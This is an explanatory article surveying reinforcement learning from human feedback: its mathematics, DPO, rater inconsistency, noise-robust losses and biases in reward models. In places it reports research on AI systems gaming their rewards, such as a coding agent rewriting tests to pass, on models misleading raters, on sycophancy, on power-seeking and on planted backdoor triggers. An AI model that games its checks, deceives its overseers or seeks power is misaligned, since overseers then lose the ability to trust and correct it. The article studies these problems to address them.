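# The limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward error, disagreement and strategic behaviour

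## How RLHF works and what the surveys of it cover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare the language model's responses, and a separate model, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score well on the reward model. The method is most useful where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny answer. Criteria for funniness that a computer could maximise are very hard to state, though most people can say which of two jokes they like better.

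Language models need this kind of training because pretraining, their first phase, only teaches them to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he keeps revising, Lambert (2025) illustrates this with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then went on to generate text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other tuning, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

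In TAMER, an early system for learning from human feedback, people scored an agent's actions, and the agent learned from a model of those scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues applied human comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI's InstructGPT established the standard method for language models in 2022, and RLHF then got much of the credit for ChatGPT's success. RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which Lambert divides into instruction tuning on example answers, preference-based fine-tuning (where RLHF belongs), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running tests on code. RLHF handles much of what no program can check, which Lambert describes as largely style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

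### The three steps

Lambert contrasts two styles of reply to a user who tells a chatbot that they have to give a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. The blunt reply tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm reply acknowledges the stress, suggests doing one quick run-through and choosing the one or two points that matter most, and then gives the user permission to rest. Suppose that instruction tuning has already produced a model that can write both.

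To collect judgments, the developers sample both replies and show them to a rater, a person who judges outputs for training. If the rater picks the warm one, the dataset gains an entry containing the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. The entry doesn't record how strongly the rater preferred the winner, or why. Raters can also give scores, corrections or written comments, but *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that pairwise comparison is the most common form of feedback. Numerical scores carry more information, but they take more effort and people calibrate them poorly.

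The next step is to fit the reward model, which turns a pile of such entries into a number for any response. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

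Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to the prompt $x$, $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\Delta$ is the gap between the two rewards. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+\exp(-z))$, where $\exp$ is the exponential function, turns any number $z$ into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of one half.

Nobody can observe $r$ directly, so the developers train a reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to stand in for it. They often start from the instruction-tuned language model and add a layer that outputs a single number. Training minimises the loss

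$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over its entries and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is small when the reward model scores winners well above losers.

For example, if the reward model scores the warm reply 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a rater picks the warm reply is $\sigma(1.5)$, about 82%, and the entry has a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the predicted chance would be 18% and the loss 1.70, and training would adjust $\phi$ to reduce the loss.

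Only the difference between the scores of responses to the same prompt matters. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. So a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and the comparisons give no basis for ranking it against the score of a response to a different prompt.

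Finally, the developers optimise the language model itself. They treat it as a policy $\pi_\theta$, a probability distribution over responses with parameters $\theta$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after instruction tuning. Training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

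In this objective, $\mathbb{E}[r_\phi(x,y)]$ is the average score of the responses $y$ that the policy generates for prompts $x$ from the dataset. Training maximises this score, the proxy reward, in place of the true objective, which is whatever the developers or users want. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the tuned policy generates more responses that the reference policy would rarely generate. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalises this divergence, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation of the proxy reward.

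The penalty is used because the reward model learned from responses like those of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable on responses unlike these. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Casper and colleagues report that without it, language models trained with reinforcement learning often end up writing nonsense.

The objective has an exact solution:

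$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that the two replies to the panicking user are the only possible ones and that the reference policy writes the blunt reply 80% of the time. The best policy then writes the warm reply 53% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 83% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99% with $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 0.25$, the policy writes the blunt reply only about 1% of the time, although the reward model predicts that almost one rater in five would choose it.

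For a real model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which makes the exact solution impractical to compute. Developers instead approximate it by trial. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers may then collect new comparisons on the tuned policy's responses and repeat the process.

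### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy: it equals $\beta\log(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both replies to the panicking user share that term, so it cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula, and the loss for a reward model becomes a loss for the policy:

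$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\Big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ is the factor by which tuning has raised or lowered the probability of a response, and the average again runs over the entries of the dataset. Each update raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with a stronger push on pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO needs no reinforcement learning loop or fresh samples during training, but it needs the same triples of prompt, winner and loser because it still fits the Bradley–Terry model to people's choices. If the raters chose badly, DPO trains the policy directly on their bad choices. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters,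 DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Lambert recounts that it caught on some months later, when developers of models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 found that it needed a lower learning rate.

### The surveys

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2025) wrote the widest-ranging survey, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which they first released in 2023 and later revised for the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. They focus most on control and robotics, where many of the techniques began, and include a section on language models. They aim to explain how algorithms and human feedback work together and where research is heading.

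Chaudhari and colleagues, whose article appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys* in September 2025, focus more on the assumptions behind RLHF. The first is that a user's objective can be expressed as a function that scores each output, and the second is that a machine learning model can approximate this function. They then treat reward modelling as Bayesian inference, in which the reward model's parameters are the hypothesis and the raters' choices are the evidence. This requires specifying how a person's hidden objective produces their choices. The Bradley–Terry model is one such specification, and the field could have chosen another. They argue that an accurate reward model would need impractical amounts of feedback, and that a model trained on less will give wrong scores to outputs unlike those in its training data. Their argument is mostly theoretical and explains where to expect errors, but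 experiments are needed to measure how large those errors are.

The standard mathematics also assumes a single person with a single reward function, whose answers contain some random noise. Casper and colleagues describe this model and propose a fuller one in an appendix. In their version, developers draw raters from a varied population, each judgment depends on the context in which the rater makes it, and a separate function describes what the rater sees, which may be less than the whole situation. They offer it as a target for future work, since training commonly ignores these factors. A later survey by the statisticians Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the premise that the feedback is noisy, subjective and often heterogeneous.

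In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues set out to list all the problems with RLHF. They concentrated on language models and reviewed more than 250 papers, according to their announcement, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*. They also reviewed ways to understand, improve and supplement RLHF, and proposed details that companies should disclose to auditors or the public, such as how they select raters and how they model disagreement. They advised treating RLHF as one safety measure among several, preferably ones that fail for different reasons.

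Two surveys from 2026 each cover one part of this subject. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) study policies that raise the proxy reward while failing or harming the true objective. They look beyond RLHF to include rewards from AI judges and from programs that check answers. They sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that imitate reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or the surrounding environment, as when a coding agent rewrites the tests. Their explanation for all of these is the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, roughly the idea that reducing many-sided human aims to one score leaves gaps that policies learn to exploit in training. They include DPO among the methods that encourage this, so in their view removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem.

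*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviews work on pluralistic alignment, which covers methods that try to represent disagreement between people instead of averaging it away. Wu and Bodhwani collected 70 works available by 14 October 2026 and built a grid with two axes. The first is what a model should do with disagreement, divided into three kinds of pluralism. The second is whose preferences define success, which can be those of a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. The grid includes only the 29 works that specified both and based the second on data about actual people. Wu and Bodhwani warn that these counts describe the works they found under their own search rules, so gaps in the grid are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

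### Tractable and fundamental problems

Casper and colleagues list 23 problems with RLHF, of which they label 13 tractable and 10 fundamental. They group the problems by the step at which each arises, with an extra group for problems that come from training a reward model and a policy together.

| Where the problem arises | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Finding representative raters and getting good judgments from them; raters with harmful biases; raters who poison the data; careless mistakes; raters who see only part of the situation; bias in how developers collect data | Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well; models can mislead raters; cost trades off against quality; richness of feedback trades off against efficiency |
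| Reward model | Evaluating a reward model is difficult and expensive | A reward function represents even one person's values poorly; one reward function cannot represent a diverse society; reward models can misgeneralise from correct labels; optimising an imperfect proxy leads to reward hacking |
| Policy | Optimising a policy well is hard; adversaries can exploit policies; the pretrained model brings in biases; reinforcement learning narrows the range of outputs | Policies can fail in deployment even after perfectly correct rewards; optimal agents tend to seek power |
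| Joint training | Reward model and policy shift the data that each depends on; efficiency conflicts with keeping the policy from overfitting the reward model | None |

A problem is tractable, in their sense, if better practice within RLHF could reasonably deal with it, for example by choosing and training raters more carefully or checking their work. A fundamental problem can be fully solved only by a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. Better RLHF may still reduce it, but developers have to avoid the rest by using something else or compensate with other safety measures. Eight of the ten fundamental problems fall under feedback and the reward model. If this classification is right, a better reinforcement learning algorithm would leave most of the fundamental problems unsolved.

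The authors call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft. For example, no amount of effort will eliminate careless mistakes, but they classify these as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks clearly help. They give a reason for every label in an appendix, where they describe five of the 23 classifications as marginal, including that of reward model misgeneralisation as fundamental.

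Some of the other labels look debatable too. The survey classes evaluating a reward model as tractable because developers can pay for thorough evaluations, but classes the trade-off between cost and quality in feedback as fundamental because budgets are finite, even though money is the obstacle in both cases. The appendix also describes the problem of representing a diverse society as a limitation of AI alignment in general, which suggests that replacing RLHF would not solve it. The survey defines RLHF as a combination of feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation, so DPO, which has no separate reward model, arguably falls outside it. But a rater fooled by a confident wrong answer gives DPO the same misleading feedback. A developer can therefore infer from the label "fundamental" that RLHF alone will not be enough, but can infer little about whether any given alternative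 would be.

The list also dates from 2023, when the leading models included GPT-4, Bard and Llama 2-Chat and the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" had not yet been coined. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial from October 2026, still counts one entry, reward hacking, among the significant open problems. Casper and colleagues said that evidence was missing on other entries. They did not know how far RLHF causes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, or how feasible it would be for a malicious rater to plant a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They also could not say exactly why ChatGPT models had become more politically biased after RLHF, though they suspected the way OpenAI chose its raters.

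## Errors in honest human judgments

A rater who tries to answer truthfully can still pick the wrong response. Asking the same people twice is one way to test how firm such choices are. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier answers. The responses answered questions the participants had once asked ChatGPT. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

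Casper and colleagues collected agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three well-known RLHF projects, which compared raters with each other or with researchers. If people repeat their own choices only about two-thirds of the time, as this small sample of ten people suggests, some of the apparent disagreement between people comes from individuals being inconsistent.

### Lapses and hard tasks

Raters get bored, lose concentration or run short of time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracks this in three raters who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, they gave the same label about 1.4 to 1.5 times in a row on average. By the sixth or seventh batch, this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9, and their agreement with each other fell most steeply in the batches where long runs became common. The trend was clear for two raters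 and weak for the third. Sentiment labelling is simpler than comparing two chatbot replies, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

Discarding quick answers is a poor way to filter out lapses, because speed is a poor guide to care. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used mouse movements to follow what raters read while they compared responses. Raters went back to a response in about half of the trials, and those who re-read agreed more with other raters. Long reading times were associated with lower agreement, probably because the hardest pairs take longest.

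More care wouldn't fix every error. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked raters to list the flaws in short summaries of long passages. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writer had planted and tried to make hard to detect. The raters had no time limit and were told to take long enough to cover all possible criticisms at least 90% of the time. They found the planted flaws in 27% of cases, plus or minus five percentage points. Casper and colleagues cite this work for the finding that raters missed over half of the critical errors in summaries. Raters missed a larger share of the planted flaws, though these were unusually well hidden.

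The two kinds of error have different effects on training. A distracted rater may err in either direction, whereas a rater who can't see a flaw will tend to favour whichever response hides its flaws best. (A policy can learn to exploit this, and raters who see only part of the situation face a related problem.)

### Preferences made on the spot

So far the rater has had a preference to get wrong. In the position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that often there isn't one. They draw on survey research going back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They place raters' answers on a spectrum according to how much each reveals about what the rater values:

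- A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across different wordings of the question. It carries the strongest signal, although even a genuine preference may be only half-formed.
- A constructed preference is one that the rater assembles on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. It carries a partial signal, which may not hold in another context.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task or the interface, for instance when a rater misunderstands what to score. It carries no signal about values.
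- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task demands it. It carries no signal either.

One rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model greets them and offers help, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, because people have little to form a view about in a routine greeting. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the answer can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which interpretation comes to mind.

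To see how common such cases are, the researchers searched two datasets of human scores, PRISM and PluriHarms, for pairs of very similar items that the same person had scored. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms, where the wording of the prompts varied more. In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs were exact repeats. The researchers classified 25 of these (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. Because they had picked these 44 pairs for being inconsistent, the 57% can't be applied to labels in general.

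Scores may also exaggerate how inconsistent raters are. Someone whose idea of "50 out of 100" changes from day to day could still prefer the same response in a pair each time, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choices between clearly better and clearly worse responses probably rest on stable preferences. They are more worried about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support. They reject inattention as the explanation because raters who passed attention checks were still inconsistent.

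When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, which they took as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But the filter may partly be selecting strict raters, since a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers say it is still an open question whether such filtering produces a better reward model.

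In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) used a method from psychology to test how well raters know their own choices. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, presented it as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title of "morning star" with Venus. When shown the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

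When participants in this experiment justified their choice, they could no longer see the two responses side by side, and some of their justifications described the response they had originally picked. A missed swap therefore doesn't show that the original label was arbitrary, though a written reason is weak evidence that a rater holds a settled preference.

### Errors that raters share

Developers can reduce many of these errors by averaging over raters, as long as the errors point in different directions. Averaging can't remove a lean that the raters have in common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could produce one. Raters often work for the same vendor, on similar schedules, with similar exposure to distressing material. Suppose that strain makes them favour replies that console the user at once over replies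 that move on to advice. If a fraction $f$ of the judgments come from raters under strain, and strain raises the chance of preferring the consoling reply by $\delta$, then the average chance rises from $p_0$ to

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, however many raters the company hires.

Quality checks usually measure how far raters agree with one another, and people who make the same mistake agree. Testing the reward model on held-out comparisons doesn't help if those labels come from the same workforce. Correlation between raters causes a further problem, which is that the data look more precise than they are. For $N$ raters in equal groups of $n$, with one judgment each and a correlation $\rho$ within groups, the effective number of independent raters is

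$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

A workforce of 1,000 in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, is worth about 48 independent raters.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk assumed all of these values for illustration. They offer a hypothesis, predictions and an audit plan, but no measurements. They report that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, which is different work. Their most direct prediction is that raters favour consoling replies more as their exposure to distressing content grows, and testing it requires records that only companies hold.

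Shared errors with other causes are better documented. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers and experts rated the same messages for several aspects of empathy. Their median agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the crowd's ratings were too generous by the experts' standard. Hiring more crowd workers who rate this way would only give a more precise estimate of the same inflated average. In an example closer to RLHF, Casper and colleagues note that asking raters to choose text that satisfies certain constraints can push them all towards evasive answers.

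### What a comparison leaves out

Leaving out the strength of a preference can also reverse a ranking, as in a small example from Casper and colleagues. A response of type A is always worth 1, and raters always see this. A response of type B is worth 10, but raters recognise its value only 40% of the time and otherwise score it 0. The average value that raters perceive in B is

$$0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 0 = 4$$

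which is four times the value of A. Yet in a direct comparison A wins whenever the rater overlooks B's value, which is 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores A above B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, and training then steers the policy towards the response that is worth a tenth as much.

Collecting more labels doesn't help, because A still wins 60% of the time. Majority voting makes things worse. If five raters judge each pair independently and the developers keep the majority verdict, A wins about 68% of the time. Numerical scores would put B ahead here, since even its mistaken average of 4 is higher than A's 1, but only if raters used the numbers consistently.

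### Random flips and noise-robust losses

Researchers usually measure the damage done by wrong labels by reversing some of a dataset's labels at random. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with the helpful part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogue dataset and with TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. They reversed 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels and trained reward models based on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-3-1.7B. For each prompt, an instruction-tuned model wrote 20 responses and the reward model picked one. GPT-5 then judged whether the pick was better than the model's default response, so a 50% win rate means the reward model added nothing.

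| Model and dataset | Standard loss, 0% | 20% | 40% | Robust loss, 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | 80.0 | 78.3 | 69.7 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 72.6 |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4 | 76.4 | 69.1 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen, dialogue | 63.4 | 55.5 | 43.9 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3 | 76.2 | 63.3 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 71.6 |

*Win rates (%) by share of labels reversed*

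With the standard loss, reversing a fifth of the labels lowered the win rate by 1.7 to 7.9 points. Reversing two-fifths lowered it by 10 to 20 points and left the Qwen dialogue model picking worse responses than the default. DPO was more sensitive to reversed labels in the same setting. Its win rate with Llama on dialogue fell from 85.4% to 80.4% with a fifth of the labels reversed, and to 69.8% with two-fifths reversed.

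A short calculation shows why flipping the first fifth of labels does so little. If a share $\eta$ of labels flips regardless of content, a true preference probability $p$ becomes $(1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p)$ in the data. The warm reply to the panicking user had an 82% chance of winning and a reward gap of 1.5. With 20% of labels flipped, it wins 69% of the time and the fitted gap shrinks to about 0.8. With 40% flipped, it wins 56% of the time and the gap is about 0.26. The warm reply stays ahead in both cases, so the random flips weaken the signal without reversing it, and enough data can make up for the loss.

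The 0% condition also contains noisy labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and Wu's participants agreed with that dataset's labels only 56% of the time. If 39% of the labels were wrong, flipping 40% of all labels at random would raise the share only to 48%, because many flips would correct an existing error. A reward model trained on data with that many flips still won 70% of comparisons, which suggests that the 39% estimate is too high for this part of the dataset or counts many labels that are merely debatable.

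The robust loss in the table is Wang and colleagues' own. Where $\Delta$ is the gap between the reward model's scores for the labelled winner and the labelled loser, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{\exp(\Delta)+a}{\exp(\Delta)+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\hat\eta}{1-\hat\eta}$$

Here $\hat\eta$ is the developer's guess at the noise rate. Setting it to zero restores the standard loss, which pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks firmly against the label. Mislabelled pairs tend to be among these. When $\hat\eta$ is above zero, the push fades out for such pairs, so training largely ignores them. Nobody knows the true noise rate, so developers have to tune $\hat\eta$ by trial. In theory a guess that is too high does no harm, but the basic version of the loss for DPO proved sensitive to the setting.

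The method also assumes that every pair has a right answer and that raters find it more than half the time. In the example of A and B, they find it 40% of the time, so a robust loss would treat the correct labels as noise.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Human Preferences Flip* that it is unrealistic to treat mistakes as random flips with a fixed error rate, because the chance of a mistake depends on how long and difficult the responses are and how close they are in quality. In the retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, slight preferences changed more often than strong ones, which fits this view. Wu tested the consequences by training reward models on HH-RLHF with different labels reversed. With a random 30% reversed, a small reward model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from one trained on the original labels. When Wu instead reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest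 reward gaps, the model ranked 40% of test pairs differently, nearly the 44% that resulted from reversing half of all labels at random.

This test overstates the harm because it reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs, while a rater who was guessing would get half of them right. It still shows that a single noise rate is a poor guide to the damage. Accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual measure of a reward model, also gives little warning. In Wu's experiment, reversing a random 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, even though the gaps between scores were already shrinking.

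Xu and colleagues propose a loss that estimates a separate chance of error for each pair, using the length of the responses, how predictable they are to the language model, and the gap between their rewards. If the estimate passes one half, training reverses the label. This is closer to how people make mistakes, but developers have to train an extra model alongside the policy, and the estimate depends partly on how the policy itself ranks the responses. If the policy makes the same mistake as the raters, its ranking gives no reason to doubt their labels.

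### Better raters and richer feedback

No loss function can recover what raters never noticed, so the alternative is to collect better judgments. Experts are the obvious choice for medical advice or difficult code, and judging by the empathy ratings, raters' training seems to matter for softer qualities too. Expert labels cost more, so a fixed budget buys fewer. Casper and colleagues describe a similar trade-off for long conversations. Including them means collecting less or worse feedback because they take so long to read, but leaving them out makes RLHF less effective for such conversations.

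Raters can also get help from a model. When Saunders and colleagues gave raters eight model-written criticisms of each summary, they found 45% of the planted flaws, up from 27%, and took only slightly longer. The raters also became harsher. They found fault with 78% of the model's own summaries, up from 54%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Their criticisms were about as likely to be valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). But they still missed most of the planted flaws, and the model that helped them had learned from the same pool of raters, so it may have learned some of their habits.

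Developers can also ask raters for more than which response is better. Scores would correct the result for B, but they vary more between raters than comparisons do, and they depend on the order in which the responses appear. A slider for the strength of a preference combines the two formats, but requires a more complicated model of how each rater uses it. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) avoids numbers by having raters judge which of two preferences is stronger. Corrections show what a better response would look like, but they take skill and time to write. Written comments can hold the most information but are the hardest to turn into a reward.

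Labels that carry more information still need to be accurate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on graded answers, which record how much better one response is than another. Accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench was 80% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and 76% when half were. Accuracy held up well on safety but suffered more on difficult chat and reasoning. Raters are also likely to struggle in those two areas, so low-quality labels may do the most harm there.

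Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small share of items, sometimes in different words, to find out which answers are stable before training on them. This requires a few duplicate labels but no new algorithm. It can detect guesses and answers swayed by a passing mood, but not the error of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developers meant "supportive".

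## How reward models err and how optimisation magnifies the error

Even if raters judged every pair correctly, a reward model could learn to reward the wrong thing, because many functions fit the same comparisons. Suppose the more informative answer in every training pair is also the longer one. A function that measures information and a function that counts words then predict the labels equally well, and counting words is easier. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that collecting more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove this ambiguity.

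Reward misgeneralisation occurs when the labels are right but the reward model generalises wrongly from them to new outputs. It can go unnoticed while the outputs resemble the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a reward model whose training data always favours longer answers. The model keeps rewarding length even when answers are far longer than any in the data and the extra words no longer help.

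The comparisons also give little information about how large the gaps between scores should be. If raters always choose one response over another, the loss $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ keeps shrinking as the gap $\Delta$ grows but never reaches zero. The final gap then depends more on the network and on when training stops than on how much better the response is. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026), the error in the learned reward can therefore grow without limit even when the loss is as low as it can go.

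### Biases in current reward models

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in four recent reward models and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the recent models led the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a widely used benchmark for reward models. To test for length bias, the researchers paired correct and wrong answers to school maths problems. The correct answer was either about 170 words long or padded to about 480. An unbiased reward model should pick the correct answer equally often with or without padding. The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the correct answer was unpadded, but often picked it when it was padded. Padding had the opposite effect on several of the recent models, making them more likely to score the wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference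 for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

All five models also penalised hedging. They tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged, and hedging the correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Their scores also varied with the position of the correct answer in a list and with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. On questions they otherwise got right, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time. Most of these tests used questions with checkable answers, so the size of the biases in open-ended conversation is less certain.

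Errors that a reward model learns in one subject can also spread to others. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) fine-tuned a leading reward model on 1,000 pairs of medical or financial advice, with the harmful reply labelled as better. Before fine-tuning, the model never scored harmful advice above sound advice in their test pairs. After training on medical pairs, it did so in 86% of pairs from seven other domains, and after training on financial pairs, in 97%. The shares were lower, at 17% and 37%, on open-ended questions such as what the model would do with one wish.

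Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, so this result shows how far a bad lesson can spread, but not that correct labels produce one. In their control experiment, which is closer to the ordinary case, they trained the same reward model on 1,000 pairs in which both replies were sound medical advice and the politer one was preferred. Training on this narrow, harmless preference raised the share of test pairs in which harmful advice scored higher from 0% to 9.5%, and cut the average margin in favour of sound advice from 37 points to 3.

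### What benchmarks predict

Most benchmarks give a reward model a fixed set of responses and count how often it ranks the better one higher. They can miss large changes in what the model favours. The two reward models that Puri and Prakash trained to favour harm lost only about 5 points overall on *RewardBench 2*, and still scored higher than an unmodified model from the same family. Their safety scores fell further, by 6.6 and 11.0 points, but remained at 85% or more.

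*RewardBench 2* found that a reward model's benchmark score is a good guide to its performance in best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. For reinforcement learning, it concluded that a good score is necessary but not sufficient. It advises developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model in their own setting instead of just downloading the model.

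*R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models that had similar benchmark results but very different effects on the policies trained with them. Both were generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, while the other's performance collapsed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that benchmark scores tracked the quality of reward models overall, but a higher score did not always produce a better policy. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter model kept its answers at a much steadier length.

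In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe reward models that reason before scoring. These models did better on validation tests than models that answer directly, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

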